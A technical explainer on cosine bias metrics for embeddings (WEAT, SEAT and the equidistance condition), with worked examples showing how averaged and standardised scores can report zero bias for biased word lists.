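# Does a zero bias score mean fairness? The equidistance condition for cosine bias metrics

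## What do cosine bias metrics measure, and why does a zero score matter?

Researchers use cosine bias metrics to judge whether a language model ties supposedly neutral words, such as job titles, more closely to one social group than to another. The metrics compare embeddings, which are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a model uses to represent words, sentences or longer texts. Training arranges these vectors so that items with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The best-known metric comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* the following year. The paper used GloVe, a ready-made set of 2.2 million vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on about 840 billion words of web text.

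Word vectors trained on human writing reflect the society that produced it. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with female terms in GloVe, and the results correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. So these metrics partly measure, fairly accurately, who holds which jobs, though it may still be bad for a program to act on that information.

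### One bias, worked out by hand

"Close together" needs a definition, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

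The division removes the effect of length, so only direction counts.

A bias metric applies this to two kinds of word. A target is a word under test, which ought to be neutral between the groups in question. An attribute set is a list of words that stand for one protected group, meaning a group, such as women or men, that might suffer from the bias. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, take their list of protected characteristics from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, religion, disability and age. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, add the condition that every word in one set should have a counterpart in the other that differs only in the group. If the female set is "she, female, woman", the male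 set should be "he, male, man". They also point out that a lean towards one group is not a fault in a word like "aunt", which, unlike "nurse", is female by definition.

Suppose vectors had two entries instead of 300, with "he" at (4, 3), "she" at (3, 4) and "nurse" at (0, 2). Their lengths are 5, 5 and 2. For "nurse" and "she", the products add up to 0 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8 / (2 × 5) = 0.8. For "nurse" and "he", they add up to 6, so the cosine is 0.6.

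The association of a target t with an attribute set A, usually written s(t, A), is the average cosine similarity between t and the words in A. If the female set contains only "she", the association of "nurse" with that set is 0.8. Adding "woman", at (5, 12), whose cosine with "nurse" is about 0.92, would raise the association to about 0.86. The individual bias of the target is the difference between its associations with the two sets, s(t, A, B) = s(t, A) − s(t, B). With one pronoun in each set, "nurse" has a bias of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 toward female.

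Now take a word at (1, 1), halfway in angle between the two pronouns. Its cosine with each is about 0.99, so its individual bias is zero. This zero means that the word is equally close to both groups, but people sometimes misread it as meaning that the word has nothing to do with either.

### From a test to a yardstick

Caliskan and colleagues modeled their metric, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that uses people's reaction times to infer how readily they pair one idea with another, such as flowers with pleasantness or men with careers. WEAT uses cosines instead of reaction times. It takes two sets of target words (for example, "programmer, engineer, scientist" and "nurse, teacher, librarian") and two sets of attribute words (male and female words), computes the individual bias of each target, and compares the totals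 for the two target sets.

WEAT tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of targets do not differ in their relative similarity to the two attribute sets. It pools the targets, splits the pool in half in every possible way, and counts how often a split produces a larger difference than the original grouping did. The test that pairs male and female names with career and family words has eight names on each side, which allows 12,870 splits. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a larger difference than the original grouping. WEAT also yields an effect size, a standardised version of the gap between the two sets of targets, which was 1.81 in this test.

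This is a sound enough way to detect bias, which only requires establishing whether these words have an association of the expected kind beyond what an arbitrary grouping would give. Measuring bias also requires a scale on which a higher number means more bias and a particular number means none, and a significance test does not guarantee such a scale. A positive result shows that some bias exists, but a null result is weaker evidence that there is none, since the bias may lie in words that were not tested. Caliskan and colleagues warned that WEAT's p-values and effect sizes do not mean what they mean in the human experiment, because the "subjects" are words and not people.

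Other researchers nevertheless soon began using WEAT to measure how much bias an embedding contains. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), an early paper on removing bias from embeddings, says that the closer the WEAT statistic is to 0, the less bias there is. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), the long draft that preceded their 2024 paper, lists several more works that used WEAT to validate a debiasing method or to compare models. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues write that WEAT began as an indicator of bias and became a predictor of it "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 papers from the main language-technology and fairness conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

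*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists later versions of the test that use images, speech and generated video rather than words. It also repeats the conventional reading of the effect size, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. That convention comes from Cohen's d, a statistic for comparing groups in ordinary experiments, and a reader who follows it would probably take 0.05 as almost no effect.

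### What May and colleagues warned against

The clearest objection to reading the score this way came early, in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). May, Wang and colleagues extended WEAT to sentences by putting the original words into bland templates such as "This is Katie". They ran the resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) on seven systems that turn sentences into vectors. With male and female names and career words, the effect size was 1.74 for a simple system that averages GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT, then Google's new language model. With European American and African American names and pleasant or unpleasant words, BERT's effect size was 0.05.

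May and colleagues argued strongly against concluding that the newer models were less biased, even though the results suggested this at face value. SEAT, like WEAT, "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". The models had learned from ordinary human text and nobody had done anything to remove bias from them, so it would have been odd for the bias to disappear by itself.

May and colleagues' own results gave a second reason for doubt. Two of their tests compare how male and female words associate with the arts and with either mathematics or science, so one would expect similar results. For BERT, the sentence version of the mathematics test found a strongly significant association (p = 0.00001), but the science test found none (p = 0.14). For GPT, an early OpenAI model, the pattern was reversed (p = 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science). Anyone who ran only one of the two tests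 could have judged either model unbiased, depending on the test. May and colleagues suspected that their word lists did not form coherent concepts for these models, or that cosine similarity was a poor measure of likeness for them. Schröder and colleagues' 2021 draft cites this paper among those that use WEAT to compare models, which matches its table of results but leaves out the doubts raised in its text.

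Not everyone accepted the asymmetry. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents an algorithm that looks for biases automatically, without a tester choosing the stereotypes, and argues that if an embedding reveals none, "this is evidence for lack of bias". The two positions are close, because a search that finds nothing is some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a bias if there was one. A broad automatic search might therefore justify some confidence, but a fixed list of sixteen names justifies very little when a similar list gives the opposite answer on the same model.

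### Zero as a passing mark today

Researchers still repeat this well-known warning. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) objects that the evidence for an earlier debiasing method was mainly SEAT results that were not statistically significant, and that such results cannot prove a reduction in bias. Yet two 2026 papers still treat SEAT scores closer to zero as better, so a score of exactly zero would count as perfect. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) propose a way of fine-tuning models so that they absorb less bias, and they rank it against its rivals partly by SEAT, "with values closer to 0 representing lower bias". In one of their set-ups, BERT's average effect size for gender is 0.62 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.25 after theirs; for religion it drops from 0.49 to 0.22. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and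 colleagues (2026) also offer the lowest SEAT effect sizes as part of the case for their method. Both papers also use benchmarks that do not depend on cosines, so neither relies on SEAT alone.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) is a small single-author study of stereotypes about Indian social groups. One half of it scores closed commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Voyage and Cohere. The score is the cosine between a group's name and a stereotypical word minus the cosine between the same name and an anti-stereotypical one, for instance "Dalit" with "labourers" minus "Dalit" with "CEO". Bhatnagar says a value near zero means the vectors are unrelated, and so "neutral", and leaves values under 0.01 unreported as negligible. That explanation fits a single cosine, but a difference between two cosines can also be zero when the group's name lies very close to both words, as the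 word at (1, 1) did to both pronouns.

The choice of list can change the result of a bias test. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), which presents embeddings for matching people with jobs, reports a preliminary bias check in which one variant of the model had a significant effect size of 1.508 on a test with engineering and arts occupations. The same variant had an effect size of 0.342 on one of the standard SEAT tests, which was not significant. A developer who had run only the standard test could have reported no significant bias. Ready-made software such as *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness tools, makes this easy to do. It includes WEAT, with the guidance that a large effect size in either direction indicates strong bias, but leaves users to work out what a small one means.

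By contrast, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, use WEAT to detect an association. They first found that several language models rate female candidates lower when a job advertisement uses words like "competitive" and "decisive". They then looked for a matching association in embeddings and found effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. May and colleagues' objection does not apply to this result because it is a positive finding.

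Embeddings are often an intermediate stage in a longer computation, but bias in the cosine matters more when an application uses it directly. Schröder and colleagues, in the draft, give the examples of grouping documents by topic and estimating how similar two texts are. A search program can also turn a query into a vector, compare it with the vector of every stored document, and return the documents with the highest cosines. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes its answer from the documents this search returns. Puttick and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that relies on the similarity between a job advertisement and an application. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit of résumé retrieval by embeddings, in which White-associated names were favored in 85% of comparisons.

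Systems like these rank results by cosine similarity, the same quantity that bias metrics examine. With the invented vectors above, a search for "nurse" would rank a document with the same vector as "she" above one with the same vector as "he", because their similarities to "nurse" are 0.8 and 0.6. The ranking would be the same if the similarities were 0.601 and 0.600, because sorting depends only on which is larger. Whether a difference under 0.01 is negligible therefore depends on how the system uses it.

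May and colleagues' warning is mostly about a tester's choice of words, which better lists would improve. Even with better lists, summarizing several words in one number creates an arithmetic problem. If "engineer" is at (2, 0) in the same plane, its cosine is 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he", so its individual bias is −0.2. Averaging that with the 0.2 for "nurse" gives exactly zero, though neither word is neutral. A metric must therefore meet some further condition before its zero can be trusted.

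## When may a metric report no bias?

"Nurse" and "engineer" averaged to zero because 0.2 and −0.2 cancel. Schröder and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, define bias so that this cannot count as neutrality. Take n protected groups, represented by attribute sets A₁, …, Aₙ, and a target t that ought to be neutral between them. The target is biased if its association with one group exceeds its association with another:

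s(t, Aᵢ) > s(t, Aⱼ) for some i and j

A set of targets is biased if it contains at least one biased target. A list of 300 occupations is therefore biased even if 299 are neutral and only "nurse" leans slightly toward the female words. A lean of any size in either direction counts, so an occupation that leans against the usual stereotype is just as biased as one that follows it.

With two groups, this means that a target is biased whenever its individual bias is not zero. With more groups, a target is biased if its associations with any two of them differ. For example, a word with associations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 with three religions is biased, but comparing only the first two would miss this.

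### The condition and its two halves

The equidistance condition turns this definition of a biased word into a test for metrics. Write b for the metric and b₀ for its no-bias value. For a single target, the condition is:

b(t) = b₀ if and only if s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for all i and j

For a set of targets T = {t₁, …, tₘ}, it becomes:

b(T) = b₀ if and only if s(tₖ, Aᵢ) = s(tₖ, Aⱼ) for all i, j and k

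Schröder and colleagues call a metric "unbiased-trustworthy" if it gives its no-bias value when, and only when, every target has the same association with every group.

The no-bias value need not be the lowest value on the scale. In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues called b₀ the "minimal bias score", but that name does not fit a score that can fall below its no-bias value. For example, the individual bias s(t, A, B) is negative for any word that leans male, and its no-bias value of 0 is in the middle of its range. The 2024 paper treats the no-bias value and the lowest value separately.

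"If and only if" sets two conditions. Every target must be equidistant whenever the metric gives b₀, which rules out false zeros. The metric must also give b₀ whenever every target is equidistant, which rules out false alarms. For example, a metric that scores words by their cosine with "she" alone, with 0 meaning no bias, fails both conditions. In an invented plane where "he" is at (4, 3) and "she" is at (3, 4), a word at (4, −3) is at right angles to "she" and scores 0, but its cosine with "he" is 0.28, so this is a false zero. A word at (1, 1) is equally close to both pronouns but scores 0.99, which is a false alarm.

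A useful condition has to rule out both false zeros and false alarms, because a metric could avoid false alarms by always returning 0, or false zeros by always returning 1. A false zero can lead a developer to release a biased embedding unknowingly, and a false alarm can lead them to repair words that were already neutral.

### Should opposite biases cancel out?

Schröder and colleagues do not let biases average out because a single biased word can do harm even if the rest of the list is neutral or leans the other way. For example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical search for doctoral students in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory holds 127 student pages that are nearly identical except for the names. An embedding that places computing terms closer to male names would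 rank John's page above Mary's. The same embedding may well place "homemaker" closer to Mary, and the two biases may be equal in size, but Mary's page would still rank below John's.

An average is still a reasonable measure for someone who wants to know whether a model's occupation words lean male as a whole, and in that average 0.2 and −0.2 do cancel out. *PowerBench* (2026) tests whether language models' refusals of requests to shift power depend on the language of the request. Refusal rates averaged over models vary little between languages, so no language is at a large general disadvantage. Individual models do have large language biases, but these differ from model to model, and any two models' language rankings barely agree. The average is informative about the models as a group, but a user who relies on one model is still subject to that model's full bias.

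Models averaged 50.53% on *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a test of how Dutch language models treat LGBTQ+ identities, where 50% is neutral. But RobBERT scored 62.87% and Fietje-2 scored 46.83%.

Bhatnagar's score for open-source models sets negative values to zero before averaging, so that preferences against a stereotype cannot offset preferences for it. But a preference against a stereotype is also a bias by the definition above, and a list made up entirely of such preferences would score zero.

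Research on automated decisions makes a similar distinction between group fairness, which compares averages across groups, and individual fairness, which considers how each person fares. *The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2024) links aggregated scores to group fairness and the scores of single targets to individual fairness. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) shows how far the two can diverge. In its example, ten people in three groups are seeking a good outcome, such as a loan. A program accepts exactly half of each group, so the acceptance rates are equal, but it rejects two of the five people who deserve the loan and accepts two of the five who do not.

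Speicher and colleagues measure unfairness between people with inequality indices from economics. Such an index is zero when everyone receives the same benefit, so it gives no false alarms. It also falls whenever some benefit passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Since the index cannot go below zero, any unequal distribution must score above zero, so it gives no false zeros either. Their index is 0.2 on the example above.

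Speicher and colleagues split the index into unfairness between groups and unfairness within them, and prove that minimizing only the between-group part can raise the total. Similarly, a debiasing method that changed the biases of two words from 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 and −0.2 would reduce the average to zero while doubling the size of each bias. Speicher and colleagues accept that a focus on groups may be justified, for legal reasons among others.

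The comparison with people is limited because the "individual" in individual bias is a word. Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that in word embeddings "there are no clear individuals". The strict rule is still better for a score meant to support a claim of no bias. An average is fine as long as people present it as a measure of which way a list leans overall.

### Where equidistance comes from

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had already applied the idea of equidistance to embeddings rather than metrics. The first goal of their debiasing method was to make neutral words such as "nurse" equidistant between pairs such as "he" and "she". They argued that unequal distances suggest bias, but closeness alone does not. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also somewhat close to "man", as one would expect of words for human beings.

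The method first finds a gender direction, a single line through the vector space that captures most of the difference between female and male words across ten pairs. A "neutralize" step then removes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along this direction and rescales the rest to length 1. In the two-dimensional example, the gender direction runs from "he" to "she", along (−1, 1). Neutralizing leaves both "nurse" and "engineer" pointing along (1, 1), halfway between the pronouns. This makes the two jobs' vectors identical in two dimensions, but in 300 dimensions the other 299 would change only by the rescaling.

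"Nurse" is now equidistant from "he" and "she", but it may still be closer to one word in another pair. If "woman" is at (5, 12) and "man" is at (4, 3), the same place as "he", the neutralized "nurse" has a cosine of 0.92 with "woman" and 0.99 with "man". The "equalize" step fixes this by moving the pair instead of the neutral word. It gives "woman" and "man" the same component outside the gender direction and equal and opposite components along it. Both cosines are then 0.96.

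The general proof is short. After neutralizing, a neutral word w has no component along the gender direction. After equalizing, the difference between the two words of a pair, e₁ − e₂, lies entirely along that direction. The two vectors are therefore at right angles:

w · (e₁ − e₂) = 0, so w · e₁ = w · e₂

All the vectors have length 1, so these products are the cosines, and w is equally similar to both words in a pair. It can still be more similar to one pair than to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "babysit", which would end up equidistant from "grandmother" and "grandfather", and also from "gal" and "guy", but presumably closer to the grandparents. They also mention a drawback of equalizing "grandmother" and "grandfather", which is that it erases a difference in usage, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

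The later condition is weaker because it compares average similarities to whole attribute sets. A word with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 with two female words, and 0.5 with each of two male words, has the same average similarity to both sets, but it would not meet Bolukbasi and colleagues' standard of being equidistant from the two words in each pair. Whether equal averages are a good enough standard of neutrality is a separate question from whether a metric detects them reliably.

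### Skew and stereotype

A list of words can fail to be equidistant in two ways, and some metrics detect only one of them. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) draws the distinction with a classifier that assigns male pronouns to every profession. The classifier is heavily biased toward men, but it does not stereotype, because it treats nurses and engineers alike.

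De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tested language models on sentences that mention two occupations and have the pronoun blanked out, so the model must choose between "he" and "she". They computed separate F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) for each gender and for sentences whose expected answer follows or contradicts the occupational stereotype. Skew is the average gap between the genders, and stereotype is the average gap between the two kinds of sentence. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, had a stereotype of only 1.3 but a skew of 61.2. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative, had a stereotype of 32.8 and a skew of 9.2. The researchers suggest that models trade one bias for the other, but they compared only six models, which is weak evidence for a trade-off.

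Their data include a more extreme case. After they fine-tuned BERT on text in which they had balanced the genders, it scored 64.7 and 64.5 for male pronouns and 14.8 and 14.8 for female ones. By their own formulas, that is a stereotype of 0.1 and a skew of 49.8, so a tester who measured only stereotype would have found almost no bias. The case is easy to miss because the paper appears to have swapped these two figures, and its discussion accordingly credits the fine-tuning with eliminating skew. The fine-tuning nearly eliminated stereotype instead, and the skew was somewhat higher than the 43.8 of ordinary BERT.

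In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues carry the distinction over to cosines. A set of targets has a skew if its average association with one group is higher than its average association with another. It has a stereotype if the difference between the associations with two groups is not the same for all targets:

s(t₁, Aᵢ) − s(t₁, Aⱼ) ≠ s(t₂, Aᵢ) − s(t₂, Aⱼ) for some t₁, t₂, i and j

With two groups, skew means that the individual biases do not average to zero, and stereotype means that they differ from one another. "Stereotype" is a technical term here, so it would also apply if engineers leaned female and nurses leaned male.

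| Bias of "nurse" | Bias of "engineer" | Average | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

A metric that meets the equidistance condition cannot give b₀ for a set of targets that has a skew or a stereotype. If it gives b₀, the condition requires each target to have the same association with every group. Averaging over the targets preserves this equality, so there is no skew. The difference between a target's associations with any two groups is zero for every target, and therefore the same for every target, so there is no stereotype either.

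One skewed or stereotyped list that scores b₀ is enough to disqualify a metric. The plain average of the individual biases fails on the first row of the table, and their standard deviation fails on the second.

Conversely, a metric that always reacts to both skew and stereotype can never give a false zero, although it might still raise false alarms. Suppose some target is closer to one group than to another. If the difference between those two associations is the same for every target, its average is not zero, so there is a skew. If the difference varies between targets, there is a stereotype.

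### Comparing one model with another

Even a metric with a reliable zero can mislead people who use it to compare models. Schröder and colleagues therefore also require magnitude-comparability, which means that, for a fixed number of targets, the highest and lowest scores that any choice of targets could produce must be the same for all attribute sets. Otherwise, a score might be high in one model and low in another only because the two models place words like "he" and "she" differently.

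The individual bias s(t, A, B) shows the problem. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, and let â and b̂ be the averages of the scaled vectors in A and B. The individual bias then equals:

s(t, A, B) = cos(t, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

A cosine is at most 1, so no target can have a bias larger than ‖â − b̂‖, the distance between the two averages. For the positions of "he" and "she" used so far, this distance is about 0.28, so the bias of 0.2 for "nurse" is about 71% of the maximum. If the pronouns were at right angles in another model, the distance would be about 1.41, and a bias of 0.2 would be only 14% of the maximum.

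Real models differ at least as much. With 25 pairs of gendered words, Schröder and colleagues report a distance of 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa and 1.123 for the large version of BERT. A bias of 0.15 would be about three-quarters of the maximum for DistilRoBERTa and 13% of the maximum for BERT. Their highest figure, 5.206 for XLNet, cannot be right under their definition, because the average of vectors of length 1 has a length of at most 1, so two such averages can be at most 2 apart. The other figures still vary enough to support their argument.

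Neither requirement implies the other. The individual bias is a difference between two associations, so it is zero exactly when they are equal. It therefore meets the equidistance condition, but it is not magnitude-comparable. The share of targets that lean female minus the share that lean male is magnitude-comparable, because it ranges from −1 to 1 wherever the gendered words lie, as long as â and b̂ differ. But it gives 0 for "nurse" and "engineer" together, which is a false zero. Schröder and colleagues find that the effect size of WEAT is also magnitude-comparable but not trustworthy.

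Schröder and colleagues describe magnitude-comparability as necessary for comparing models, but it is not sufficient because it fixes only the two ends of the scale.

### Only the exact value counts

The equidistance condition restricts when a metric may give exactly b₀, but it doesn't constrain any other value. For example, a metric that raised each individual bias to the tenth power before averaging would meet the condition, because the result is zero only when every bias is zero. Yet "nurse" and "engineer" would score about 0.0000001, which is small enough to round to zero.

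A cruder metric could return 0 if every target is equidistant and 1 otherwise. It would satisfy both requirements but be nearly useless for comparing models. Two averages of cosines in a real embedding are almost never exactly equal, so almost every model would score 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues included a similar all-or-nothing setting in their metric, under which any overlap with the gender direction, however small, counts in full. They thought this strictness might suit cases like the student search, where favoring a candidate even slightly because of gender would be unacceptable.

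In research on automated decisions, Speicher and colleagues similarly distinguish conditions that determine whether an algorithm is fair from measures of how unfair it is. The equidistance condition is the first kind. It can show that a metric's score of zero is untrustworthy, but a developer whose model scores 0.03 needs another way to decide whether that is small.

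## How can the WEAT effect size be zero when every word is biased?

The WEAT effect size does not meet the equidistance condition, even though it is computed only from individual word biases that do. It averages these biases within each of two sets of target words and then divides by their standard deviation, and either step can hide a bias.

For two sets of targets, X and Y, the effect size d is:

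d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words w in X and Y)

The numerator is the difference between the average bias of X and the average bias of Y. The denominator is the standard deviation of the biases of all the targets in X and Y, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the overall average. The two averages are one standard deviation apart when d is 1 and equal when d is 0, the no-bias value.

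Averaging the squares gives the "population" standard deviation. Some researchers instead divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of words, which gives the "sample" standard deviation. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses this version. It lowers d by about 13% with four target words and 3% with sixteen, so two programs can give slightly different scores for the same vectors.

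### One list of jobs, two scores

Suppose A now holds the male words and B the female ones, so that a positive bias is a lean toward male. A model gives four jobs these invented biases:

engineer +0.3, pilot +0.3, secretary −0.3, nurse −0.3

Suppose X contains "engineer" and "secretary", and Y contains "pilot" and "nurse". The biases in each set average to zero, so the gap is zero and d = 0, although none of the four words is neutral. If X instead contains "engineer" and "pilot", and Y contains "secretary" and "nurse", the averages are 0.3 and −0.3. The gap is then 0.6, the population standard deviation is still 0.3, and d = 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, the highest possible score. The embedding is the same in both cases. Four of the six ways to split the words evenly between X and Y give d = 0.

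Schröder and colleagues use this pattern to prove that d is not trustworthy. Each word in X has a partner in Y with the same bias, so the averages are equal however large the biases are. The partners don't have to be similar words. With one attribute word per group and all vectors scaled to length 1, two targets have the same bias whenever the difference between their vectors is perpendicular to the difference between the attribute vectors. In 300 dimensions, "engineer" and "pilot" can meet this condition and still differ in every other respect.

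Few testers looking for gender stereotypes would group engineers with secretaries, but they have to guess in advance which words belong together, and their guess may not match the model's biases. A program can also sort the words. In *The SAME Score*, Schröder and colleagues computed WEAT on short biographies and sorted the occupations into X and Y by the gender balance of the data they were testing. When they reduced the data from 10,602 biographies to samples as small as 106, WEAT scores changed more than those of two metrics that don't need this sorting. They attribute this to the sorting, which can change with the sample, and expect a well-informed grouping by hand to help.

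Published tests often swap the roles of the target and attribute words. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), for example, uses female and male terms as targets and words for art and science as attributes. The swap leaves the numerator of the effect size unchanged, because it combines the same four average cosines (X with A, X with B, Y with A and Y with B). Only the standard deviation in the denominator changes, so a score that was zero because of cancellation remains zero, provided the new standard deviation is not also zero.

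That paper also applies WEAT to every hidden layer of BERT and reports the average effect size. Effects can also cancel across layers, since a d of 1 in one layer and −1 in another would average to zero.

### Shared leans and undefined scores

Cancellation between opposite biases is not the only way to get a zero. The table gives d for several sets of four biases.

| Biases in X | Biases in Y | Gap | Standard deviation | d |
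|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, −0.3 | +0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +0.3, +0.3 | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| +0.3, +0.1 | +0.3, +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| +0.8, +0.8 | +0.2, +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| +0.3, +0.3 | +0.3, +0.3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| +0.0001, +0.0001 | −0.0001, −0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 |

In the third row, every word leans male, by 0.2 on average, but d is still zero. Adding the same amount to every word's bias raises both averages equally and leaves the spread unchanged, so d stays the same. For example, each word's bias differs by 0.5 between the second and fourth rows. "Secretary" and "nurse" lean female in one row and male in the other, but d is 2 in both.

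The third row also has a stereotype in the technical sense, because its biases differ from one another. A skew without any stereotype requires all the biases to be equal, as in the fifth row, and d is then zero divided by zero. Schröder and colleagues argued in a 2021 draft that d ignores skew, but they relied on a case of this kind, where d is undefined. Their conclusion is still correct, as the third row shows.

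The sixth row is a perfectly neutral list. The equidistance condition requires a score of 0 here, but d is undefined. Schröder and colleagues rightly call this a serious problem, but they go slightly too far in suggesting that a score should be 0 whenever all the biases are equal. If every job leans male by 0.3, a score of 0 is wrong. Making the software return 0 whenever the standard deviation is zero would therefore correct the sixth row but create a new false zero in the fifth. Returning 0 only when every bias is zero would be safe, but it would not fix the first and third rows.

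Rounding errors can produce a misleading effect size d where it should be undefined. Suppose a debiasing method makes every target exactly equidistant in theory. Because a computer stores a limited number of digits, the biases may come out as tiny rounding errors instead of zeros. The standard deviation is then tiny as well, so d depends only on rounding errors and could fall anywhere from −2 to 2. In principle, the method could receive a bad score even though it worked exactly as intended.

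### Why the score stops at 2

The biases in the last row of the table are 3,000 times smaller than those in the second row, but the score is the same. Multiplying every bias by the same positive number multiplies both the gap and the standard deviation by that number, so it cancels.

The range of d follows from a short calculation. Call the gap D, and let V be the average of the variances within the two sets, where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. When the sets are equal in size, each set's average lies D/2 from the overall average, so the variance of all the targets together is V + D²/4. Therefore:

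d = D / √(V + D²/4)

V cannot be negative, so the square root is at least half the gap and d lies between −2 and 2. It reaches −2 or 2 only if V is zero, meaning that all the words within each set have the same bias. After their proof, Schröder and colleagues add that the biases of the two sets must be equal and opposite, but their lemma requires only equality within each set. The fourth row of the table shows that the biases need not be opposite, since all its words lean male.

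*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the WEAT paper, mentions the maximum of 2 in a footnote, right after a footnote giving Cohen's conventional labels for small, medium and large effects. But Cohen's d normally divides the gap by the spread within the groups, √V, so it has no upper limit. The WEAT effect size and Cohen's d nearly agree for small effects but diverge for large ones. By the population formulas, the WEAT score of 1.81 for names with career and family words would be a Cohen's d of about 4.3.

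The limit also assumes that X and Y are the same size. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), which applies WEAT across languages, adapts the test statistic to sets of different lengths. If one set contained a fifth of the words, d as defined above could reach 2.5.

With only one word in each target set, there is no variation within the sets, so V is always zero. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that d must then be 2 or −2, whatever the words are, if each attribute set also has one word. The same is true with more attribute words, and the only exception is a tie, for which d is undefined. When they compared "dog" with "cat" using "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, the gap was only 0.001, but the effect size was 2. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", and as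 more female when they were "woman" and "man", with the maximum effect size both times.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their examples show this for very short lists, but the first and third rows of the table show that WEAT can also miss bias altogether, so d can't be corrected just by lowering it.

Dividing by the spread makes the range of d the same in every model, as magnitude-comparability requires. The distance between the average male and female vectors limits how large an individual bias can be, and this distance varies from model to model. Because it multiplies every individual bias alike, the division cancels it out of d. The same cancellation also removes any information about how large the biases are.

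### Separated words with a low score

The effect size d does not reliably measure how well a model separates stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones either. Suppose X and Y each contain m words, and every word in X leans further toward male than any word in Y. You could then identify a word's set from its bias alone. How low can d be in this case?

Adding a constant to all the biases does not change d, so one can place the border between the sets at zero. Let S be the sum of all the words' distances from the border. The gap between the averages is S/m, however the words share S among them. The standard deviation is largest when one word accounts for all of S and the others sit at the border, in which case it equals S√(2m − 1)/(2m). Dividing the gap by this gives the lowest possible score:

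d = 2 / √(2m − 1)

Strictly separated sets can come arbitrarily close to this floor. For two words per set, the floor is about 1.15, so very short lists cannot produce a low score if the sets are separated. For 25 words per set, it is about 0.29.

In a hypothetical model, 24 male-stereotyped jobs have a bias of 0.001, one has a bias of 0.3, and 25 female-stereotyped jobs have a bias of −0.001. Every male-stereotyped job has a higher bias than every female-stereotyped job, yet the effect size d is only about 0.33. In a second model, 20 of the 25 male-stereotyped jobs have a bias of 0.01 and five have −0.01, while 20 of the female-stereotyped jobs have −0.01 and five have 0.01. Ten of the fifty words are biased in the direction opposite to the stereotype, but d is 1.2. The first model separates the two groups better and has by far the largest single bias, but its d is lower because that one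 extreme word inflates the standard deviation.

The floor is also the typical score of words sorted at random. Over all the ways of dividing 2m words into two equal sets, d² averages exactly 4/(2m − 1), whatever the biases are, as long as they are not all equal. For the four jobs above, the six values of d² are 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 4/3. With eight words in each set, as in the test of names and careers, the root mean square of d over all such divisions is 0.52, a medium effect by Cohen's labels.

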